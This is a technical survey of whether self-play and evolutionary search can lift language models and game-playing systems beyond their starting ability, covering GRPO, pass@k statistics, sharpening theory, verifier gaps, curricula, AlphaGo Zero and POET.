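# Whether evolutionary and self-play search can produce capabilities beyond the solver's starting ability

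## What it means to exceed a starting ability

Self-play and evolutionary search are two ways an AI system can improve with little new material from people. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, or on practice problems that a copy of itself wrote. In evolutionary search, a computer repeatedly varies a pool of candidates, scores them and builds on those that score well. Both ideas are decades old, but much of the recent work applies them to large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

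Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. Bailey, Wen and colleagues note in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) that nothing in principle bounds what a self-play system can learn, but that existing versions for language models plateau. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested a related kind of training and concluded that it left models bounded by the abilities they started with. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what should count as a new ability.

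### How the loops work

All of these methods need a solver and a verifier. The solver is the model or program that attempts the problems, and whose ability we want to measure. The verifier checks whether each attempt is correct. It may be a suite of tests for a computer program, or a comparison with the known answer for a school mathematics problem. It may also be the compiler for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Sometimes the verifier is another model, which gives a much weaker guarantee that the attempt is correct.

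The simplest loop is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from its own answers after they are checked. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and two are right. Right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, so the average is 0.25. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts that average from each score, so before some rescaling a right answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The training step then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make answers like the right ones more probable. The base model is the model before any of this training.

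If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that step. This happens often. *SWE-growth* (2026), a study of self-play for software repair, reports 63 groups of attempts. Every attempt failed in 47 of them and passed in 3, which left 13 groups to learn from.

In self-play, a system supplies its own opponents or problems. In the symmetric form, both sides have the same role. For example, a checkers program plays a copy of itself, the rules determine the winner, and training makes the winner's moves more likely. The improved program then plays both sides, so the opponent is always about as good as the learner.

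In asymmetric self-play, one copy of an agent, the proposer, sets problems and another, the solver, attempts them. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) calls the two Alice and Bob and illustrates the idea with a hallway of 25 positions. Alice walks some way along the hallway, and Bob has to get back to where Alice began. Bob loses a point for every step, and Alice earns a point for every step Bob takes beyond Alice's own total. If Alice walks six steps and Bob needs fifteen to return, Alice earns nine points. Once Bob can return in six, Alice earns nothing for that walk and needs to find a harder one. Alice does best with the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do, so the pair produce gradually harder exercises without a teacher.

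With language models, the exercises are written problems. In Bailey and colleagues' system, the proposer reads a theorem that the solver has failed to prove and writes a simpler, related one. Lean checks the solver's proofs of both. The simpler theorem is meant as a stepping stone, an easier problem whose solution makes a harder one learnable.

Evolutionary search needs no training step. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used it to look for short sorting networks, which are fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps, in this case ones that put any 16 values in order. Hillis's computer held 65,536 candidate networks, scored each by how many sample sequences it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, spliced the survivors together in pairs, made occasional random changes, and repeated this for up to 5,000 generations. The best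 network it found had 65 steps, compared with 60 for the best known network.

Hillis then let the test inputs evolve too. Each member of a second population carried 10 to 20 test cases and scored a point for every case that the network at the same spot on a grid failed to sort. As soon as many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread. This search, called co-evolution because the two populations change in response to each other, produced a network of 61 steps.

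### Four outcomes that often pass for one

Hillis describes the co-evolving runs as "consistently better and faster". Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that self-play reduced the number of supervised episodes needed to learn a task and in some cases led to a higher final reward. Each summary combines two findings. We need to distinguish four outcomes, because a result can establish one without establishing the others.

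One kind of improvement is that the system learns to solve the same problems sooner. Two training runs may both end up solving 60 problems out of 100, with one using half the resources. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to their training runs and found that several common adjustments, including the selection and ordering of training problems, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling and barely moved the ceiling itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls raising the ceiling and getting there faster "frequently conflated objectives". Even a claim of speed depends on which resources are counted. Sukhbaatar and colleagues left out the episodes between Alice and Bob and counted only those on the target task. That is reasonable when outside feedback is the scarce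 resource, but less so when computation is.

The system may also solve the same problems more reliably. If training lifts the success rate on a problem from 5% to 90%, the practical value is large, yet the base model already had about a 92% chance of solving that problem at least once in 50 tries. This is usually called sharpening, which means making answers the model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. An average score cannot distinguish sharpening from new ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares model A, which succeeds half the time on every problem, with model B, which always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the rest. Both average 50%. The paper therefore proposes counting the share of problems that a model solves with at least some chosen reliability. Raising that threshold from 20% to 80% drops A's share from 100%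 to zero, while B's stays at 50%.

A wider reach is a stronger result. Reach is the set of problems a system can solve within a stated budget of attempts or computation, and it widens when the system solves problems it could not solve before within that budget. Evidence of a wider reach has to identify the problems solved, because a system that gains ten problems and loses ten others has the same total score as before. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing only the software around a model can alter which tasks it solves without improving the overall result.

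The last outcome is a better improver, meaning the procedure that proposes and selects changes to a system. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates claims about the product, meaning the final system, from claims about the process that made it. Hillis's plain search ended with much better networks than it began with, but its rules for mutation and selection stayed the same. Showing recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at producing further improvements, requires evidence about the improver itself. A swap test can provide such evidence by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget.

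### Fixing the starting point

A language model's starting ability can be measured in at least three ways: using the weights alone, the weights inside a harness, or the weights with many attempts. In the same experiment, a system can exceed its starting ability by one of these measures but not by another.

A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a language model that turn it into an agent. It determines what the model sees, which commands it can run and when it has to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The weights were identical, and the 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers in the field present as meaningful advances. *Scaffold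 Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites earlier figures of 33% and 62.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on a related benchmark, depending on how much effort went into drawing out its abilities. Harnesses can also affect scores for reasons unrelated to ability. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 13 trials were lost because two harnesses supplied a different copy of the program Node from the one the grader used.

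A system might keep its weights fixed and rewrite its own harness, raising its score from 46% to 55%. It has then improved on the same weights in the old harness, but it may do no better than those weights would in a good harness that somebody had already written. A paper that reports only the first comparison is easy to misread.

A model's measured starting ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Extra training on correct functions raised the one-attempt score to 37.7%, a clear gain over the original model's one-attempt score but far below its 100-attempt score. The best temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words)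 also varied with the number of attempts. For one of the smaller models in the study, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, so a base model tested at the wrong setting will look weaker than it is.

Self-play and evolution both use a great deal of computation, and the initial system might have produced better results if given the same amount. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore ask for a budget-matched comparator, which is the result of using that computation on a simpler method, such as sampling the initial system many times and keeping the best answer.

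Evolutionary searches also have starting points. Most of the shortest known sorting networks for 16 inputs begin with the same 32 steps, and Hillis seeded the entire initial pool with them. Human designs therefore supplied more than half the steps in the 61-step network. The encoding also allowed no network of fewer than 60 steps, so the search could have matched the human record but could not have beaten it.

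### Pass@k

The standard measure of what a model can do in several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then it fails with probability 1 − p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k for a set of problems is the average of this quantity over the set. The top three rows below use success rates that Chen, Tworek and colleagues give for three example problems. The bottom row is an even harder case.

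| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The true success rate p is unknown in practice, and substituting the observed rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of the n attempts includes a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 200 attempts, this method estimates pass@100 at 50%, while substituting the observed rate gives 39%. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, even if some attempts were nearly correct.

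Pass@k has two limits as a measure of reach. First, it assumes a verifier that can pick out the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one working program for 77.5% of problems in 100 attempts, but when the researchers had to choose one program by the model's own confidence, without running the tests, the figure fell to 44.5%. Second, a high score can come from luck, because pass@k tends to 1 as k grows for any p above zero. Dragoi and colleagues show an untrained model reaching a perfect score in 8,192 attempts on probability questions whose test set contained only 30 different answers, where guessing would do about as well. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random strings of words would include a correct solution, but reply that the base models in their study succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses are also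 much less likely when a program must pass a whole suite of tests.

### What zero successes can show

Claims of new ability often rest on problems that the base model never solved in testing. If it failed all 128 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, which is the solution for p of (1 − p)^128 = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. At a 2.3% success rate, another 32 attempts would include at least one success slightly more than half the time.

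If a solver's success rate on a problem is p = 0.3% per attempt, it will fail all 128 attempts about 68% of the time, since 0.997^128 is roughly 0.68. Most such problems would therefore enter a collection of "unsolvable" ones, but the solver would then solve about 9% of them within 32 new attempts (pass@32), with no training in between.

Something close to this happened in a real experiment. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 128 times on each of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. They kept the 719 it never got right and set aside 360 of them for testing. When they ran the same untrained model again on the test problems, it succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and solved 7.5% of the problems, or about 27, within 32 attempts. (If every problem had the same 0.3% success rate, the model would be expected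 to solve about 9%. The actual figure is lower partly because many problems have rates near zero and a few have rates well above the average.) A trained model that also solved 7.5% of this set within 32 attempts would have gained nothing from training, even though the untrained model had initially failed 128 times on every problem it solved.

Smaller samples are even weaker evidence that a task is beyond a solver. A solver that completes a task half the time will fail four attempts in a row one time in sixteen. *SWE-growth* examines whether tasks on which every attempt fails are beyond the model's reach or whether the model only lacks successful examples to learn from. After 12 training steps on demonstrations from a separate teacher model, the model sometimes succeeded on three of five tasks that it had previously failed in all four attempts. This result fits either explanation, and with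 so few attempts, luck may account for part of it.

Further failed attempts lower the upper bound on a solver's success rate, but slowly. At 95% confidence, ruling out a rate of 0.3% takes about 1,000 consecutive failures, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. No number of failures rules out every rate above zero, so "never solved" only means that the solver failed in the attempts it was given.

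## What theory allows and rules out

Failed attempts cannot prove that a problem is beyond a solver, so researchers have also looked for mathematical limits on what training can achieve. Five arguments suggest that such a limit exists. They hold under their assumptions, but some of those assumptions fail when there is an exact verifier, and a good supply of easier problems can make an impractically long search short.

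### When every attempt fails

The simplest argument comes from the training step itself. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all pass, and its formula shows why. In a group of G attempts, the advantage of attempt i, which measures how well it did relative to the others, is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training step multiplies each advantage by the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more probable, then adds up the results. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) works through the case in which every attempt earns the same reward, c. The mean is then c and the standard deviation is 0, so every advantage is (c − c)/(0 + ε) = 0, the sum is zero as well, and the weights stay where they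 were. (Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. It can still move the weights, but it carries no information about the problem.)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group earn the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With a success rate of 0.1% and groups of eight, this happens 99.2% of the time. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts while training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on grade-school mathematics. All four attempts failed in 55% of the groups, and all four passed in another 14.5%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for all 156 steps. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation between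 performance and the share of problems with no correct attempts (r = −0.86). Weaker models also fail more problems, so the correlation alone does not show which causes which.

The zero depends on subtracting the group's mean, though. Nie and colleagues instead gave every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from the answers it tried. They prove that, on average, this push raises the chance of at least one success in a group if p is above zero. With groups of four, the trained model answered 73.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 28.4% under the standard rule and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the standard rule reached 81.7%. It therefore gained little with groups of four largely because it had too few attempts, and the model had plenty of room to improve. Even so, the new rule mostly produced sharpening,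 raising success in one attempt by 11.9 points but success within 100 attempts by only 2.2.

This repair is weakest when p is small, which is when it is most needed. The average push is proportional to the slope of p, meaning how fast p changes with the weights, and that slope shrinks along with p. A language model gives nearly every string of words some probability, so p is seldom exactly zero. But at a success rate of one in 100 million, the push toward correct answers is too small to distinguish from the noise of training.

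Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more elaborate training methods help when a model never succeeds. The model had to list the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, where each graph had ten branches of ten nodes. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced no correct paths, and it still produced none after training with any of four methods. One method encourages varied attempts. Two others score each intermediate step by continuing from it several times and counting successes, so the scores are also zero when no continuation succeeds. Using a stronger model for the continuations gave nonzero scores, but the trained model still produced no correct paths.

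The points above concern training on only one problem or one kind of problem. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update from training on one can raise the success rate on another. The zero-gradient argument does not limit how far this transfer can go.

### What a closed loop can learn

A broader argument concerns information. Suppose a model writes its own exercises, grades its own answers and trains on the results. Whatever it learns about the world has to come from what the model and its verifier already held, because nothing else enters the loop. Information theory has a precise version of this idea, the data-processing inequality. Write W for the state of the world, M for the model and verifier at the start, and M′ for the model after training. If M′ depends on W only through M, then

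I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Further rounds of training leave the bound in place.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, answer this objection by saying that the gain is computational. A model holds knowledge that is hard to extract, and training can make that knowledge easier to use. The product of two large primes, for example, determines its factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in every position, but the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing itself. Mutual information measures what could be worked out with unlimited computation, so it does not measure these gains.

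*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much more accurate a language model's answers become when it keeps only those it judges correct. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and this filter raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles it was right 9% of the time, and the filter added 17 points. A sudoku grid contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas a model that never learned a trivia fact cannot work it out from the question. Smaller models in the same family had the same information in the grid but gained almost nothing on sudoku, apparently because they could not check a grid reliably.

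Many systems described as self-improving are also not closed. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision but may include teacher models, verifiers and other outside components. The inequality still applies to such a system, but the bound has to include all the information those components contain or can observe.

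### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues developed a theory of what a model can gain by learning only from its own evaluations of answers. The model scores answers with a self-reward, such as its confidence, and training shifts probability toward the highest-scoring answers. In the case they analyze in most detail, the self-reward is the base model's log-probability for the whole answer. Let y\*(x) be the base model's most probable answer to a prompt x. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it would produce the base model's most probable answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

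Finding a language model's most probable answer can be hard, even though the model can easily calculate the probability of any given answer. The model writes one piece of text at a time, and the most probable opening may not lead to the most probable answer. In the worst case the search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

The cost of sharpening depends on coverage, or how much probability the base model already gives to its favorite answers. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C, the average of 1/π(y\*(x)) over prompts, where π is the base model's probability. If the favorite answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. If it has a probability of one in a million, C is a million. They prove that any method that only samples answers from the base model and reads off their probabilities needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

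C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples, where |Π| is the number of models that the learner is choosing among. A simple method nearly matches this bound: sample many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one and train on it.

Methods that deliberately explore unfamiliar answers can sometimes do much better. For one simple family of models with d adjustable numbers, C can grow exponentially with d, while the number of samples needed by Huang and colleagues' exploration method grows only polynomially. This result requires the base model's most likely answer to be clearly more probable than any other. Low coverage therefore does not always prevent improvement, though real language models are far more complicated than this family.

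This theory has a ceiling by definition, because sharpening moves a model toward the base model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, a perfectly sharpened model gives it almost every time. Whether the most probable answers tend to be right is an empirical question. When Huang and colleagues trained Phi3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 sampled answers, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose by 19% relative to its standard output, but on grade-school problems it rose by less than 2%. With some weaker models, choosing among more samples made accuracy worse. None of these theorems covers training in which an outside verifier checks which answers are correct.

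### The gap between generating and verifying

Sharpening works only if a model is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues turn this condition into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of answers from a model f. Now let a verifier g filter or reweight those answers, and write f[g] for the result. The gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

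Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right, but 45% are right among those it approves when it checks its own work. Training the model on the approved answers can turn this 15-point gap into improvement only if the answers vary in quality, the checks distinguish better answers from worse ones, and the trained model reproduces the approved answers faithfully. If training loses at most 2 of the 15 points, the new model's accuracy rises by at least 13 points.

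The verifier can be as simple as a majority vote among the model's own answers, which gave a positive gap on three test sets in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong.

Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of filtering and training, using Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. The model became more reliable on problems it could often solve, but lost some of the rare correct answers that had let it solve a wider range of problems. These models are old, and newer ones may not saturate at the same speed.

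Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this leveling-off with a pair of equations:

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE

Here U_s is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking, and E is a driving force that grows with the difference between them. The researchers assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier and progress stops. If E is proportional to the difference and α is twice β, the solver's total improvement is twice the initial difference. The resulting exponential curves fit several models well. Adding outside verification raised the limit, and it mattered little when in training the researchers added it.

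This description is fitted and does not prove that networks must behave this way. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a model can become more certain of wrong answers. Most importantly, the ceiling comes from a verifier whose advantage runs out. A proof checker remains just as exact throughout training, so the equations give no reason to expect training with one to stop at the same point.

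### Self-play as imitation

Some methods called self-play have a ceiling for another reason. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), every prompt comes with a reference answer. The current model writes its own answer, and training makes the reference answer more probable relative to the model's. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a form of adversarial imitation learning. One player looks for a reward that distinguishes the expert's answers from the learner's, and the other changes the learner to earn more of that reward. In simplified form, they play the game

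max over r, min over π, of E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r)

where r is the reward, π is the learner, E is an average over answers from the expert or the learner, and ψ restrains the size of the reward. Once the learner's answers have the same distribution as the expert's, no reward can tell them apart and there is nothing left to learn. For SPIN with ideal training at each round, Li and colleagues prove that a standard measure of the distance to the expert, the KL divergence, shrinks to at most 1 − 1/β of its previous value. The parameter β, which must be at least 1 here, limits how far each update can move. With β = 2, the distance at least halves every round.

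They then trained Qwen3-4B with their variant of the method on 50,000 examples. Its average score on four tests of knowledge and common sense rose from 63.2% to 65.6% after one round, 66.3% after two and 66.7% after three. In a run of six rounds, the score leveled off after the third. Imitating a fixed target would produce this pattern, but other causes, such as reusing the same prompts, could produce a similar one.

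In SPIN, the quality of the reference answers limits how good the model can become, and the training signal can be misleading where the model's own answer is already better. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to methods in which a preference oracle, typically another language model, compares answers. In these methods, the learner moves toward whatever the oracle favors. Neither result covers games such as chess, where the rules decide who wins, or a proposer and solver working with a proof checker, because these systems have no expert answers to match.

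### What an exact verifier adds

A solver that cannot predict whether its attempt is correct learns something from every exact verdict. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit at a success rate of 50%, about 0.08 bits at 1%, and less than a millionth of a bit at one in 100 million. Repeated checks can therefore supply a great deal of information about problems of middling difficulty, but very little about problems that the solver almost always fails.

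A laboratory measurement clearly brings in information from outside the loop. The Lean compiler is a fixed program, so under a strict reading of the data-processing inequality, its verdicts add no information beyond what its code already determines. But that code determines whether any given formal proof is valid, so a bound that includes the compiler does not rule out any theorem provable in the system and sets no practical limit. A software test suite contains much less information. Once a program passes every test, running them again gives no information about the mistakes they miss.

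### Eight steps at one in ten

An exact verifier is of little use if the solver never succeeds. Stepping stones address that problem by changing the cost of the search. Suppose a solution consists of eight independent steps, and the solver gets each one right one time in ten. If the verifier only checks the complete solution, the success rate is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, and the solver needs 100 million attempts on average. If the solver can check and learn each step alone, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 80 in total. Even a few intermediate checks make a large difference:

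| When the solver gets a check | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| After all eight steps | 100,000,000 |
| After each block of four steps | 20,000 |
| After each pair of steps | 400 |
| After every step | 80 |

The figures in the table are for a solver that masters each step or block after one success. If it needed 50 successes each time, every figure would be 50 times larger and the ratios would stay the same. Mastery need not be perfect, since a solver that becomes 90% reliable on each step will complete all eight 43% of the time.

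Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, prove a general result for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning. If each of L stages needs about n samples, training in stages needs about L × n samples, compared with about n^L for training directly on the final task. The stages can be shorter versions of the task, or the full task with less of a correct solution filled in at each stage.

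This saving depends on the difficulty being spread across the stages. Suppose seven steps each succeed 90% of the time and the eighth succeeds once in ten million attempts. A direct search takes about 21 million attempts, and a staged one still takes about 10 million. Staging may help just as little with a proof that depends on one improbable idea, unless someone finds a way to break up the idea.

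Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task shows the effect in a real model. When they added graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data, the model learned to solve the ten-branch graphs that every other method had failed to solve, with no change to the basic training algorithm. A model trained only on the five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones. But easier graphs did not always help. On graphs with two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. On graphs with branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither strategy works on the harder graphs. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the researchers did not need to know in advance which size was useful, but the mix had to include it.

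Somebody or something has to supply the decomposition. Prakash and Buvanesh could generate smaller graphs at will. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a reference solution, so someone must already have solved the problem. Bu and colleagues' theorem assumes that suitable stages are given. In self-play for theorem proving, the proposer has to find these stages. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a simpler theorem is true, but not that proving it will help with the harder one.

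The count of attempts must therefore include the search for stepping stones. If a proposer has to try 1,000 exercises to find each useful one, and assessing an exercise takes ten attempts, the eight steps take 80,000 attempts. That is a thousand times the ideal figure, but the direct search takes 1,250 times as many. This advantage disappears if the proposer cannot identify which exercises are useful.

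### What only measurement can settle

These arguments do not establish a given system's success rate on a particular hard problem, or whether practice on exercises it can solve will raise that rate, and the outcome depends on both. Under all of the proofs, a problem that the system solves once in 100 million attempts counts as possible, but for most purposes it is too hard to solve.

A learner may also be unable to learn what its search finds. Huang and colleagues' guarantees and Li and colleagues' convergence result both assume that some setting of the model can represent the target behavior. Huang and colleagues note that training cannot always compress long step-by-step reasoning into a direct answer, so a system may still need the extra computation each time it solves the problem.

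A plateau in scores can have several causes, and the scores alone don't show which one applies. If a score stops rising after three rounds, the verifier may have no advantage left, the model may have matched its reference answers, or the proposer may have run out of useful exercises. More computation might help in the last case, but probably not in the other two.

The theorems also assume a fixed training procedure, so they concern how far that procedure can improve a solver. Whether the procedure itself can improve is a separate question, which motivated designs such as the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

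## Learning from scratch in games and simulated worlds

The clearest cases of systems surpassing their starting ability come from board games and simulated robots. The networks in these experiments began with random weights and could do almost nothing. Most of the experiments date from 2020 or earlier, which is old for this field, but later work on language models borrows heavily from them.

The forerunner was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned only by playing against itself. Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that it reached a strong intermediate level when its only input was the raw board, and came close to the world's best players once its input also included hand-made features. Self-play produced much of the program's skill, but human knowledge of backgammon was also important.

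### The AlphaGo Zero loop

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that was given the rules but no human games to learn from. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win.

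Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, and at each position along the way it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Q is the average forecast for the positions that this move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P, then shifts toward those with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path.

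Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search tries A first, but A keeps leading to poor positions, and by the end B has received 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. The search probabilities, π, follow the visit counts, so B now has 75%. These probabilities are usually better than the network's original ones.

Both sides play like this until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

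(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the forecast toward the actual result, the second moves the network's probabilities toward those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network then guides the next searches, which makes them stronger and gives the network better targets.

Self-play avoids the problem of attempts that all fail, because even when both players move at random, one of them still wins. Evenly matched play keeps each player's chance of winning near 50%, where the result of a game is most informative. The search also provides a training target for every move.

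AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat it 100 games to 0. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. That network was stronger at first and predicted professional moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day and ended up stronger.

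### What search adds and what training keeps

A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated several programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which used human data and beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
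| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero is rated 2,130 Elo points above the same network without search, which would almost never win against it. But the network alone, which simply plays the move it rates most probable, is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which did use search. Training had stored much of what earlier searches found in the network's weights, so it didn't have to be recomputed during a game. The search also needed a trained network to reach this level, since the same procedure played at random when training began with random weights.

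The size of the gap also suggests why progress lasted. Song and colleagues measured a similar gap in language models, but it soon closed. In Go, the gap was still very large after 40 days because every improvement to the network also improved the search.

In principle, the random player could have produced the same winning games by luck. But if one legal move in 20 is good enough at each turn, the chance of finding 100 good moves in a row is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. No feasible number of attempts would produce such a game from the starting network, so training expanded what the network can do in practice.

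AlphaZero, the next version, applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi champion Elmo in under two. Training used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games, so the hours alone are a poor measure of the total computation. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Scientific American reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, with the rest drawn.

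The same method worked for different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

In a board game, self-play provides an opponent of the right strength, but for a robot learning to cross rough ground, a person or program has to create suitable exercises. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, co-evolved obstacle courses with the small neural networks that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. The courses had gaps, stumps, stairs and rough surfaces.

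POET starts with one flat course and one random network, then repeats three steps:

1. It changes existing courses at random to make new ones. It keeps those on which a walker scores between 50 and 300, which rules out the hopeless and the trivial, and it gives priority to unusual courses.
2. It trains a separate walker for each course. Each training step tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and moves the weights toward the copies that scored well.
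3. It tries walkers from other courses, and replaces a course's own walker if a visitor does better.

The third step can help in unexpected ways. On the flat course, one walker learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and another 3,000 rounds on flat ground barely changed it.

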